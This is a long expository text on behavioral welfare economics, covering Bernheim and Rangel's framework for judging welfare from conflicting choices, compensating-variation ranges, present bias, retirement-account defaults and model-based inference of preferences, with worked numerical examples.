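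Questions about memory can help the analyst even when nobody knows the right decision. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma has taken a physics test and would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes and nothing if she fails. Nobody can calculate her true chance of passing, and money might mean more to her after a success than after a failure. The analyst asks what share of her science tests she has passed in the last three years. She says 70 percent, but the records show 90 percent. Once reminded of her record, she would pay $80. If further questions reveal no other error, the analyst keeps the $80 valuation and drops the $60 one. He can also calculate her loss from the error. If she were offered the security for $70 before the reminder, she would turn it down and forgo $10 of value.

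Evidence about attention can justify excluding a whole class of choice situations. People tend to favor options near the top of a list. If eye-tracking showed that they barely looked at the lower items, and they couldn't recall those items even when paid to, the analyst would have reason to think they were choosing from a shorter list than the one shown. If order made no difference in lists of two, the analyst could rely on those choices without working out exactly how people read longer lists, but would have to check that the choices between pairs didn't form a cycle.

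The same approach can be used to evaluate nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without restricting them. Bernheim supposes that Norman, who knows little about finance, would save nothing if left alone and 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements of happy retirees on cruise ships. The advertisements contain no useful information, so he misunderstands his options either way. After an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, he saves 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over zero if those were the only options. If he shows that he understood the session, only the choices he made after it count. They imply that the advertisements make him better off, though counseling would be better still if the government could afford it for everyone.

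Bernheim and Rangel would also let analysts provisionally set aside some situations, without hard evidence, when reasonable people agree that the circumstances make it difficult to think clearly. Anyone who disagrees can restore those situations and see whether the conclusions change. For some people, such as young children or patients with severe dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel accept that paternalism is then unavoidable, and suggest relying instead on the choices of similar people whose decision-making is intact.

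### Compound interest, sales tax and light bulbs

Evidence that financial education changes people's decisions does not show that it improves them. Students may save more because a teacher told them to. It would also be circular to assume that whatever educated people choose is right.

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) avoid this assumption by comparing how people value the same payment under two descriptions. Bernheim explains the design with two assets. One is a $10 investment that earns 6 percent a day, compounded, for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. The first grows to 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or about $23.97, so the two assets are the same apart from rounding. Someone who ignores compounding and adds 60 cents a day would expect only $19 from the first.

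Norman would pay at most p* for the asset described by its interest rate, and at most q* for the one described by its payoff. If p* and q* differ, the description affects him, but we can't tell from the difference which valuation to believe, because each description might draw his attention to different things he cares about. The researchers therefore also test people's knowledge of compound interest. If Norman fails the test, the analyst has grounds for excluding p* and keeping q*, his valuation of the $24.

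The size of the gap then measures how badly he chooses. If q* is $20 and p* is $16, he errs only when the interest-rate version's price is between $16 and $20, by turning down an asset that is worth more to him than it costs. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30, he makes this error 4 times in 30 and loses an average of $2 each time, for an expected loss of about 27 cents. Doubling the gap would double both the chance of an error and the average loss from one, so the expected loss grows with the square of the gap.

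An early version of the study, from 2015, presented such pairs of assets to groups that had received different kinds of instruction and to a control group. Bernheim reports that the main course substantially improved participants' understanding of compound interest. Participants said they used what they had learned, and their valuations moved in the direction that would correct a tendency to underestimate compounding. Yet the course did not make them better off overall. They responded to its motivational rhetoric rather than its substance, so they raised their valuations whether or not those valuations had been too low.

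A made-up example shows how averages can mislead. Two people would each pay $20 for a plain promise of $24, so the asset is worth $20 to each of them. Before a lecture, the first would pay $16 for the interest-rate version and the second would pay $20. The lecture has no effect on the first person but persuades the second to pay $24. Both people now make a $4 error, where only one did before, yet the bias seems to have gone because their average valuation has risen from $18 to $20.

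In the published version, Ambuehl and colleagues compare two courses, one with practice and feedback and one without. The courses look equally good when judged by financial knowledge and the direction in which behavior changes, but only the one with practice and feedback reduced the average severity of people's errors. The comparison covers a simple, artificial decision, so it can't show how much people lose when they plan for retirement. Bernheim argues that a course that doesn't improve such simple decisions is unlikely to improve harder ones, except by accident.

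Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, also compare two presentations of the same options, but they have less evidence of misunderstanding. American stores usually post prices without sales tax and add it at the register. For three weeks, the researchers added tags showing tax-inclusive prices to about 750 products in a Californian supermarket, where the tax was just over 7 percent. Sales of those products fell by about 8 percent relative to products and stores without the tags, although nobody was paying more than before. The paper's welfare analysis treats the purchases made with tax-inclusive prices as the ones that reflect what shoppers want.

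Bernheim finds this plausible but unproven. If each shopper has a single set of preferences, at least one of two conflicting choices must be wrong, and the choice made without the full price on display is the obvious one to suspect. But the tags might have changed what shoppers cared about at that moment, for example by making them think about handing money to the government. The researchers also can't say that shoppers didn't know about the tax, because their survey of customers leaving the store found that most knew about it.

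The survey does not settle the question, however. Like the pedestrian, who knows where the traffic comes from, shoppers may know the tax rate when asked and still not think of it when they pick up a deodorant. Bernheim says that evidence of such inattention would support the analysis. Researchers could look for it by asking people in the aisle what they expect to pay at the register. Without such evidence, both sets of purchases belong in the domain, and P* gives a less definite evaluation of the tax.

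Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, study whether shoppers who buy inefficient light bulbs misjudge what the bulbs cost to run. In an online experiment, participants chose between energy-saving and incandescent bulbs at a range of prices. They chose again after some received information about running costs and a control group received other information. Allcott and Taubinsky use the informed choices to judge policy, and conclude that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make consumers better off, but that misinformation and inattention alone don't justify banning incandescent bulbs. Some people still want incandescent bulbs once they know the costs, and a ban would hurt them.

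The light bulb experiment meets the requirement for a different choice better than the supermarket study does, because it gives participants facts they may have lacked. It still depends on the information correcting misunderstandings without also pushing people toward the efficient bulb. That may not hold, since people in the financial education study responded more to encouragement than to content.

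### Addiction and evidence from the brain

Bernheim and Rangel introduce neuroscience with a simple example. A person chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. We would trust the choice of x if the room was dark, if an eye doctor certified that the person was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the areas that process vision. In each case the evidence concerns whether he took in the information, and his own choices still determine which option is better for him.

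Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 analysis of addiction applies this reasoning to the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain circuits that learns which cues predict rewards. They cite research showing that addictive drugs cause this system to malfunction and exaggerate the connection between drug-related cues and the reward to come. A smoker who passes the bar where he usually smokes is then making a choice based on a faulty forecast. Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices made in the presence of such cues and rely on choices made away from them, such as a commitment to stay out of the bar. If he smokes around the cues but, away from them, commits himself not to smoke, his choices satisfy both parts of Bernheim's definition.

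How much weight can this kind of evidence bear? Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a conceptual paper by an undergraduate, sets four conditions for using it:

- The brain measurement must track the quantity that the analyst says it does, such as a forecast of reward.
- The analyst's model of how people decide must be distinguishable from rival models with different implications for welfare.
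- The analyst must state and defend a standard of welfare.
- Using the evidence in policy must be workable and fair.

Zhu applies these conditions to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which uses date of birth to decide who may never legally buy tobacco. One theory is that teenagers start smoking because cues distort their choices. The rival theory of rational addiction holds that smokers weigh the future consistently and are making no mistake. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same uptake of smoking, the same response to expected price changes and even the same stated wish to quit. They predict different brain signals, so brain measurements could in principle distinguish them. But the evidence comes largely from animals and from people looking at smoking-related images in a scanner, and it doesn't show what happens in the brain of a teenager buying cigarettes.

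The government judged the law by its effects on health, valuing each additional year of life in good health at £70,000, and did not use brain measurements to justify it. Zhu points out that no brain data could have selected this standard, because what counts as welfare has to be argued for. Bernheim and Rangel can still use neuroscience, since they have already adopted a standard, deference to informed choice, and need the evidence only to show which choices are informed. But Zhu's argument does mean that a scan showing strong activity in a reward area can't establish that a person is better off, or that a choice made without such activity better reflects what the person wants.

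### Why people can't settle it by choosing between their choices

An economist who wants to defer to people can't settle which of their conflicting choices should count just by asking them, because, as Bernheim and Rangel argue, they have to answer at some particular time. Suppose he asks someone in Amsterdam whether to honor her order for fruit or her later switch to chocolate. If she answers before the snack arrives, she is judging from a distance, just as she was when she ordered the fruit. Her answer therefore can't establish whether a judgment made from a distance is a better guide than one made with the chocolate at hand.

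In their framework, a choice about choices is one more situation to add to the domain. Adding it can leave P* unchanged or make it rank fewer pairs, but it can't resolve a conflict. To resolve one, the analyst would have to discard the choice she voted against, which gives her vote more authority than the original choice. He could ask her to choose whether her vote should have that authority, but the same doubt would apply to her answer, and so on without end. Her answers at different levels might also contradict one another.

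In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked laboratory participants to state, with money at stake, which of several rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules, and many revised their lottery choices to do so.

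These revisions are good evidence that people often regard their own inconsistency as an error. An economist who saw only their lottery choices could not have known this. The revisions are weaker evidence about welfare, because a person can break a rule of consistency while understanding every lottery, and she may revise her choice because she thinks the researchers expect it. Treating the revised choice as the right one is easiest to justify when she can say what she had overlooked the first time, because her new choice then rests on a better understanding.

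### Present bias and the long-run criterion

The choice between fruit and chocolate is a hard case because the person may understand both snacks and still choose differently a week later. Sunstein would count only choices that are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias, including present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Under Bernheim's definition, a present-biased choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstands something.

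Economists usually analyze such choices with a model that David Laibson popularized in 1997. At time t, the person values a plan of present and future consumption at

u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …],

where cₜ is what she consumes at time t and u is the satisfaction it gives her. The factor δ is ordinary patience and applies once for each period of delay. The factor β, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Many economists who use this model judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which drops β and keeps δ. This treats the extra weight on the present as a bias.

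Suppose β is 0.5, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and satisfaction equals the amount consumed. The person can have 4 units now or c units two periods later. By the long-run criterion, waiting is better whenever c is above 4.

Bernheim and Rangel work out what P* implies if every choice counts, including those the person makes in stages. They assume she correctly predicts what she will do later. If c is below 8, she never waits, because the later reward is worth less than 4 to her today and she can always take the 4 units. Taking them is therefore unambiguously better than waiting.

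If c is 12, her choice depends on how the decision is set up. If she has to make a final decision today, she compares 4 with half of 12 and waits. But suppose she can't commit herself, and next period she can take 7 units immediately instead of waiting for the 12. She will then value the 12 units at 6, so she will take the 7. Today she foresees this, and 7 units next period are worth only 3.5 to her, so she takes the 4 units now. She has chosen each of the 4 and the 12 when the other was available, so P* can't rank them.

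A temptation in the next period has this effect if it is larger than c/2, so she will give in to it, and smaller than 8, so its prospect is worth less to her today than the 4 units. No amount meets both conditions once c reaches 16, and above 16 waiting is unambiguously better.

Excluding choices made in stages narrows the gap. Bernheim and Rangel consider keeping only full-commitment choices, in which the person settles her whole plan at one moment. She can commit to 4 units now or c units later only in the present period, because nobody can decide next period what to consume today. She then chooses the c units if half of c is more than 4.

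| Which choices count | Waiting is worse | Unranked | Waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | c below 8 | c between 8 and 16 | c above 16 |
| Full-commitment choices only | c below 8 | none | c above 8 |
| Long-run criterion | c below 4 | none | c above 4 |

Full commitment removes the unranked range here, but it puts the dividing line at 8 rather than 4. It would not remove the range if both rewards came one period later. The person could then commit herself either today, when both rewards are in the future and she would wait for anything above 4, or next period, when the smaller reward is immediate and she would wait only for more than 8. P* would leave amounts between 4 and 8 unranked.

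Counting staged choices matters much more over long horizons. Suppose a period is a day and β is 0.95, a seemingly mild bias toward the present. On the full domain, giving up 4 units today for a reward in 30 days is then unambiguously better only if the reward is more than about 18.6 units. For a reward a year away, the threshold is over 500 million units. The thresholds are this high because P* allows for a temptation on every day in between, and each one reduces the value of waiting by another 5 percent. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the full domain may therefore be informative about short delays but not about saving for retirement.

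Full-commitment choices do better with such problems. When a person can move consumption freely between periods by saving at interest, Bernheim and Rangel prove that the best plans are exactly the ones she would commit to in the first period. She can choose between plans with different first-period consumption only by committing in that period, and a slight adjustment can make any two plans differ in this way. If the first period is a day, almost all her consumption comes later, and on that day she discounts between later days only by δ. Her best plan is then close to the best plan under the long-run criterion.

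This result gives the long-run criterion some support from choices alone, but the first-period view prevails only for lack of competing evidence. The person in the model might later judge her past consumption differently, but no experiment can reveal this because she can no longer choose it. Nothing in the proof suggests that her first-period view is wiser. The exclusion of staged choices is also open to question. Bernheim and Rangel defend it by arguing that a plan made at one moment reflects a single coherent outlook, but they admit that any behavior looks coherent if you examine a small enough part of it. And because the person foresees everything, her staged choices can't be disqualified as misunderstandings.

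If the analyst follows the majority of a person's choices, the result can depend on what is counted. Someone drawn to immediate rewards gives a reward extra weight only on the day it arrives. On every earlier day, she compares it with later rewards without that extra weight, so counting days would favor her long-run view. But if most of the decisions people actually face concern immediate rewards, counting decisions would favor her short-run view. Bernheim and Rangel add that the situation in which a person thinks most clearly may be a rare one.

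Bernheim accepts the medical consensus that addiction is harmful, because there is evidence of what goes wrong in the brain. He does not think this evidence extends to everyone who plans one thing and then does another. Many cultures value living in the moment, and people near death are more likely to regret working too much than too little. He wonders whether economists favor the long-run criterion because they are successful workaholics who think others should be more like them. Under his definition, the choice of fruit and the choice of chocolate both stay in the domain until someone shows that one of them rested on a misunderstanding.

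## Putting money values on gains and losses when choices conflict

A government deciding whether to tax sugar has to compare losses to some people with gains to others. A ranking of each person's options isn't enough for this, so economists try to express the gains and losses in dollars. If a person's choices conflict, and the analyst has no grounds for excluding any of them, the dollar value is a range instead of a single figure. Bernheim gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. He concludes only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person, and doesn't try to work out which amount is right.

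### Two versions of compensating variation

The standard measure is compensating variation, the smallest payment that would make a person willing to accept a change. If bus fares rise and a passenger would choose the new fares plus a payment over the old fares only if the payment were at least $10 a month, her loss is $10 a month. If a change helps her, its compensating variation is negative, and its size is the most she would pay for the change.

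If her choices conflict, $10 might be enough in one frame and too little in another. Bernheim and Rangel therefore replace the single measure with two. Let x be what she chose before the change, and y what she would choose after it if she also received a payment of m dollars:

- CV-A is the lowest amount such that y P* x for every payment above it.
- CV-B is the highest amount such that x P* y for every payment below it.

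Any payment above CV-A leaves her unambiguously better off than before, and any payment below CV-B leaves her unambiguously worse off. For payments between the two, her choices don't reliably show whether she is better or worse off. If she is willing to choose several options before or after the change, the comparison has to hold for every pairing of an option from before with one from after.

The definitions refer to every payment above or below a threshold because more money can change what she buys. With $10 she might choose something unambiguously better than her old purchase. With $20 she might choose something else that she has sometimes rejected in favor of the old purchase, so $10 would be enough but $20 would not. CV-A avoids this problem because it is set at the point above which every payment is enough.

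### What a change of frame is worth

Suppose a policy changes only the frame, for example by putting the salads first on a menu. A person picks x under the old frame and y under the new one. Both options were available each time, so neither can be unambiguously better than the other. Zero therefore always lies in the range from CV-B to CV-A, and her choices can't show whether the new frame helps or harms her.

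Excluding some choices can make CV-A and CV-B agree. Norman, for example, would pay $16 for an asset described by its interest rate and $20 for the same asset described by its payoff. If the price is $18, he buys it only under the payoff description. If both valuations count, the purchase leaves him between $2 worse off and $2 better off, so CV-A is $2 and CV-B is −$2. If he fails a test on compound interest and the analyst therefore drops the $16 valuation, both measures become −$2, which means that changing to the payoff description is worth exactly $2 to him.

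The same goes for every claim that a nudge makes people better off as judged by their own choices, although Bernheim and Rangel complain that advocates of nudges often don't say which choices they have excluded.

### A price rise from $2 to $4

The welfare effect of a price change can have a definite sign even if the frame affects how much people value the product. Bernheim and Rangel derive a formula for a simpler version of their anchored consumer, whose utility is y + d·v(z), where y is the money she has left, z is the number of units she buys, and d is again the anchor.

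For example, suppose her inverse demand, the price at which she would buy exactly z units, is d(10 − z). The anchor d is currently 1 but could range from 0.8 to 1.2. She buys 8 units when the price is $2 and 6 when it rises to $4.

Her loss has two parts. She pays $2 more for each of the 6 units she still buys, which comes to $12. She also gives up 2 units, which were worth more to her than the $4 they used to cost. Their value is the area under the inverse demand curve between 6 and 8 units, which is 6d. The total loss is therefore

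m(d) = 12 + (6d − 4) = 8 + 6d.

| Anchor | Value of the 2 units given up | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $4.80 | $12.80 (CV-B) |
| 1 | $6.00 | $14.00 (standard measure) |
| 1.2 | $7.20 | $15.20 (CV-A) |

The frame affects only the value of the 2 units she gives up. The $12 is extra spending, which is the same in every frame.

All three rows use the quantities she actually buys, 8 and 6. Recalculating the standard measure from each anchor's own demand curve would give a range from $12.50 to $15. That range measures something different, because someone who had faced the high anchor all along would have bought more than 8 units at the old price.

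CV-A and CV-B don't add up across a series of changes as the standard measure does. To be sure of compensating this consumer for the price rise, the government must pay her $15.20. If it later reverses the rise, she gains at least $12.80 in every frame, so the government can take back at most $12.80 and still be sure she is no worse off. She ends up $2.40 richer even though the price is back where it started. Bernheim and Rangel don't see this as a problem, and advise analysts to value a package of changes as a whole. They also show that if she receives more than CV-A at each step, she will never end up with something unambiguously worse than what she started with.

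### Efficiency when frames affect trade

Economists also judge policies without adding up dollars, by asking whether a change could benefit some people without harming anyone. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Bernheim and Rangel extend the idea by replacing each person's preferences with her P*. An outcome is a weak generalized Pareto optimum if no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everyone.

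At least one such optimum always exists, since anything that one person would choose from all the feasible outcomes qualifies. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, from any starting point, there is an optimum that isn't unambiguously worse for anybody, so the optima aren't limited to those in which one person gets her way.

Conflicting choices enlarge the set of optima. Suppose the consumer from the price example and a neighbor share 10 units of the same product and can pay each other for them. The neighbor's inverse demand is always 10 − z. If the consumer's anchor were fixed at 1, the only efficient division would be 5 units each. If it can vary from 0.8 to 1.2, every division that gives her between about 4.4 and 5.5 units is optimal. Starting from 5 each, under the lowest anchor she would pay only $4 per unit for a little more, but the neighbor wants $5. Under the highest anchor she would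 demand $6 per unit to give a little up, but the neighbor would pay only $5. So no trade makes both better off in every frame.

The first welfare theorem is the classic argument that competitive markets are efficient. Under certain conditions, nobody can rearrange what a competitive market produces and who gets it in a way that benefits some people without harming others. Bernheim and Rangel prove a version that allows for almost any pattern of consumer behavior. In their version, each consumer picks something she would choose in her current frame from the options she can afford, firms maximize profits, and supply equals demand. If every choice counts, the result is a weak generalized Pareto optimum.

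The proof starts by supposing that some other feasible allocation is unambiguously better for everyone. Each person's new bundle must then cost more than she could afford. Otherwise, it was available when she chose her current bundle, and P* could not rank it higher. The new bundles together are therefore worth more at current prices than the current ones. But firms already maximize profits at those prices, so they can't produce anything worth more. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the theorem depends on how firms behave and hardly at all on how consumers do.

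This is a weaker endorsement of markets than it sounds, because the more a person's choices conflict, the fewer changes count as improvements for her, and the easier it is for an outcome to be optimal. If everyone's choices conflicted about everything, every allocation would be optimal. The theorem also doesn't rule out the usual market failures, such as pollution, and it may fail once the analyst excludes some choices. For example, a market that sells Norma the yellow box is efficient if her choice counts, but if the analyst excludes that choice because she has forgotten about the pears, a trade that gets her the apples may be an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel regard such cases as a new class of market failure, and cite their own analysis of addiction as an example.

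### When the conflicts are small

The range in the price example shrinks as the anchor's influence weakens. If the anchor runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the loss is between $13.40 and $14.60. If it runs from 0.99 to 1.01, the loss is within 6 cents of $14.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this happens in general, under mild technical conditions. They consider a sequence of choice patterns that approach maximizing a single utility function, so that eventually every choice in every situation is as close as one likes to the best available option. Along the sequence, CV-A and CV-B both converge to the standard compensating variation, and generalized Pareto optima converge to ordinary ones.

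Economists had long assumed that they could ignore small anomalies, but to show this they needed a welfare measure that also worked when anomalies were present, which the result supplies. The result also means economists can adopt the framework before they agree on how large the anomalies are, because if the anomalies turn out to be tiny, the answers will hardly change.

Some rival approaches lack this property. When economists treat a person as a series of selves over time, they usually assume that each self cares only about present and future consumption. A plan that saves everything for the last period is then always Pareto optimal, because any change would make the last self worse off. This is true even if the person has no present bias.

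But the convergence result doesn't establish how quickly the range narrows. Many small conflicts can add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of mild daily present bias, so an analyst has to calculate the range before deciding that an anomaly is too small to matter.

### Default contributions to retirement accounts

Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k), into which workers pay a share of their wages. The default contribution rate is the share they pay if they do nothing, and it strongly affects how much they contribute. Changing the default mostly changes how the choice is framed, so judging the change requires deciding which choices count as evidence of what workers prefer.

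Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider several reasons workers stick with the default. Opting out may take time and effort, workers may procrastinate or pay no attention, or the default may act as an anchor that changes how much they want to save. Using models with realistic parameter values, they find that the best default, the size of the gains and losses, and the degree of ambiguity all depend on which explanation is right and which choices are used to judge welfare.

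In a made-up example, Norma would be $900 better off contributing 6 percent of her pay than contributing nothing, and Karl would be $1,500 better off contributing nothing than contributing 6 percent. Both behave as if opting out of the default cost them $1,000. If the default contribution is zero, neither opts out, but if it is 6 percent, only Karl does.

Raising the default from zero to 6 percent therefore makes Norma $900 better off and costs Karl the value he places on avoiding the paperwork to opt out. If he dislikes the paperwork enough that avoiding it is worth $1,000 to him, the two of them together lose $100. But he might value the hour it takes at only $50 if asked a week ahead, and act as if it cost $1,000 because he keeps putting it off. In that case, they gain $850 together by the long-run criterion, which disregards his present bias.

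An analyst who has no reason to prefer either of Karl's two valuations can say only that the total effect lies between a loss of $100 and a gain of $850. Enrollment records can't narrow this range, because Norma and Karl make the same choices under both explanations. If the default also acts as an anchor, Norma's $900 is uncertain too, since she may value saving less when the default is zero.

Field experiments can help show which explanation applies. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. After further experiments to separate the possible causes, Blumenstock and colleagues attribute the effect largely to present bias and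 the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

This evidence makes some models of default effects more plausible than others, but an analyst assessing welfare still has to decide whether present bias is a reason to disregard Karl's reluctance to fill in the form. Thinking about savings is a real burden for those who do it, but those who avoid it may misunderstand what they are turning down. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by using the choices of workers whom defaults don't sway to estimate what all workers want.

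Despite the differences between models, Bernheim and colleagues find reasonably robust arguments for two default contribution rates. One is the highest rate that the employer matches, and the other, contrary to the usual advice, is zero. The first suits the many workers who want the full match, because they would not have to opt out to get it. A default that suits few people, such as zero, can also have advantages if opting out is in fact easy, because it gives procrastinators a reason to choose for themselves. Since two such different defaults are both defensible, the choice data leave a lot of room for disagreement.

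### Ranges too wide to guide policy

The obvious objection to CV-A and CV-B is that the range between them will often be too wide to be useful. If one student's valuations of a keyboard ranged from $16 to $56, as the group averages did in the anchoring experiment, giving her a keyboard that cost $35 to make could produce anything from a net loss of $19 to a net gain of $21.

Even a narrow range of estimates can make a policy hard to judge. In the price example, the estimated loss to the consumer is within 9 percent of $14. If the price rose because of a new tax of $2 a unit, the government would collect $12 from the 6 units the consumer still buys. Economists judge such a tax largely by its deadweight loss, the amount by which the harm to consumers exceeds the revenue. The standard measure gives a deadweight loss of $2, while the general one gives anything from $0.80 to $3.20. The highest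 figure is four times the lowest because subtracting the revenue makes the estimates much smaller but leaves the range $2.40 wide.

Whether this matters depends on how large the tax's benefit is. If the tax reduces pollution by an amount worth $5, it is worthwhile in every frame, and if the reduction is worth 50 cents, it is not worthwhile in any. The consumer's choices fail to settle the question only when the benefit is between $0.80 and $3.20. In that range, the standard answer of $2 is precise only because it relies entirely on the current anchor, which may be accidental.

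Bernheim replies that the range is wide because the evidence really does conflict, and that analysts should not hide this by assuming a preference they can't establish. They can narrow the range when they have grounds for excluding some choices. For example, if evidence showed that people exposed to anchors above 1.1 misunderstood the product, the upper limit on the deadweight loss would fall from $3.20 to $2.60. If the grounds are disputed, analysts can report the range with and without the doubtful choices.

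This is a good defense of reporting the range, but it gives little help to an official who has to act. A retirement plan has to have some default, and keeping the present one is also a decision. The economist Michael Mandler described a similar difficulty as policy paralysis. He showed that status quo bias, the tendency to favor whatever one already has, can make the set of efficient outcomes very large. Bernheim and Rangel answer that the set is almost as small as the standard one if the anomalies are not too large, but this doesn't help with retirement defaults, which have large effects. If no evidence justifies excluding the choices people make under either default, an economist who wants a single figure has to make an assumption about how defaults distort what people want.

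## Inferring preferences through a model of how people decide

When a person's choices conflict, an economist who wants a definite answer can assume that the person has one underlying preference and that some mental process distorts it when they choose. If the economist knows how that process works, he can infer the preference from the choices. This is model-based inference, which Bernheim calls behavioral revealed preference.

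The analyst begins with a record of a person's choices and an assumption about how the person decides. For each preference the person might have, he works out which choices that way of deciding could produce, and he discards the preference if the record contains any others. He accepts whatever the remaining preferences have in common. If none remain, his assumption about how the person decides was wrong.

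### Recovering a ranking nobody displayed

Rubinstein and Salant (2012) generalize the method in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. They consider a person who ranks the same options differently in different circumstances, although the circumstances don't affect what the options are worth to her. A distortion function D lists, for each underlying ranking, all the rankings she might display. An underlying ranking fits the data if its list includes every ranking she has displayed.

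One of their distortion models covers small errors of assessment. An error can swap two options only if they are next to each other in the underlying ranking. Someone who really ranks x above y and y above z may sometimes put y above x, or z above y, but always puts x above z.

Suppose she ranks three lunches as sandwich, salad, soup in one frame and as salad, soup, sandwich in another. With three options, the model requires only that her true favorite always ranks above her true least favorite. The two rankings agree only that the salad is above the soup, so the salad must be her favorite and the soup her least favorite, with the sandwich in the middle. The model recovers a complete ranking that she never displayed, whereas P* would rank only the salad and the soup.

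The analyst can do this because her two rankings differ. If she had displayed only sandwich, salad, soup, three underlying rankings would fit, and the only thing they would have in common is that the sandwich ranks above the soup. He would then learn less than he would under standard theory, because he allows for the same error in every choice. If she had displayed one ranking and its reverse, no underlying ranking would fit, and he would have to reject the model.

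These inferences depend on the errors being small. If an error could also make the worst option seem better than the best, we could infer nothing about her preferences from her choices.

### Reading a list from the top

In their 2008 chapter, Rubinstein and Salant describe people who choose from a list, such as the products on a website. A person might choose by satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for something good enough. She takes the first satisfactory option, or the last one on the list if none is satisfactory.

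An analyst who knows that she follows this rule can work out what she thinks of two hotels, a and b, by showing them to her in both orders.

| Choice when a comes first | Choice when b comes first | What the model implies |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | both are good enough |
| b | a | neither is good enough |
| a | a | only a is good enough |
| b | b | only b is good enough |

P* is the same for two good hotels as for two bad ones, because in both cases she takes each hotel once. An analyst can tell the pairs apart by using the order of the list together with the assumed rule.

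Satisficing also has a property that Rubinstein and Salant call partition independence. If a satisficer divides the list into parts, picks from each part, and then picks from the list of winners, she gets the option she would have picked from the whole list. They show that anyone whose choices have this property acts as if she ranks the options, with ties allowed, and breaks each tie by taking either the first or the last of the tied options. For a satisficer, all the good hotels tie, and she takes the first.

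Someone who takes the first good hotel on a list may be indifferent between it and the second, or may prefer the second and have stopped reading too soon. Rubinstein and Salant's 2012 paper takes the latter view, treating satisficing as a process that distorts an underlying ranking. Bernheim objects that their analysis of lists assumes the model describes how people decide and leaves it to others to check. He also expects the distortion to disappear in some settings, such as when two options appear on a screen in positions that favor neither.

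### What a change of choice shows about attention

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a person who picks her favorite of the options she considers but may not consider every available option. The analyst can't infer anything about her preferences without some assumption about which options she considers, because she might have considered only the one she picked.

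They write Γ(S) for the options she considers when the menu is S, and assume that Γ is an attention filter:

Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S),

where S \ x is the menu without x. In words, if she is ignoring an option, taking it away doesn't change what she considers.

This assumption is reasonable for somebody who doesn't know that she has missed anything. It also holds for a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, or who considers only the cheapest, the safest and the most fuel-efficient car on the market. It holds too for someone who weighs the effort of looking into each option against the likely benefit, because losing an option she had decided to ignore gives her no reason to look at others. It can fail when the menu itself carries information. If a diner takes oysters on a restaurant's menu as a sign that its fish is fresh, removing them may change which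 dishes she considers, even if she would never consider oysters.

Suppose she picks x from a menu, but picks something else when y is removed. Under the assumption, if she had been ignoring y, she would have considered the same options as before and picked x again. So she must have considered y, and since she picked x anyway, she prefers x to y. The analyst can also chain these comparisons, because the model assumes her preferences are transitive.

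Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices reveal nothing else about her preferences. For any ranking consistent with the comparisons, the analyst can explain the data by assuming that she considered only the option she picked from each menu and those ranked below it. The model cannot fit the data only if the comparisons form a cycle.

In Bernheim and Rangel's four-menu data set, removing b from the full menu changes the person's choice from a to c, so the rule implies that she prefers a to b. Removing c from the full menu doesn't change her choice, and no other removal reveals a preference, so c could be anywhere in her ranking. The table repeats her choices and gives attention sets that fit two of the possible rankings.

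| Menu | Choice | Considers, if she ranks c, a, b | Considers, if she ranks a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a, b | a, b |
| b, c | b | b | b, c |
| a, c | c | a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a | a, b | a, b, c |

If she ranks c first, a second and b third, she overlooks c whenever b is available. P* then puts b above c, even though she prefers c to b.

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which their rule corrects P*. A supermarket has two aisles, each with room for two products, and a customer looks only in the first. She likes t best, then x, z and y. The products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The store always puts y and z in the first aisle if it has them, and puts t there only if room remains after it has placed everything else.

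Whenever the store has both x and y, only y is in the first aisle, so she never buys x. If they are the only two products, she buys y. P* therefore ranks y above x, although she prefers x.

When all four products are in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the shopper buys z. When y sells out, x takes its place and she switches to x, which reveals that she prefers z to y. When z sells out too, t joins x in the first aisle and she switches to t, which reveals that she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y. To infer this, the analyst needs only her choices and the assumption about attention, and doesn't need to know that the store has aisles.

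Bernheim and Rangel could answer that an analyst with evidence about the aisles should exclude the choices in which the shopper didn't see x. But without that evidence, the analyst gets a definite but wrong ranking from P*.

The rule can also lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. Suppose someone picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, x from {x, z}, and z from all three. Removing either x or y from the full menu changes her choice, so the rule implies that z is her favorite, although she never picks it from a pair. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that z is hard to find and that she searches for it only when she faces the difficult choice between x and y. The three-way choice may instead confuse her.

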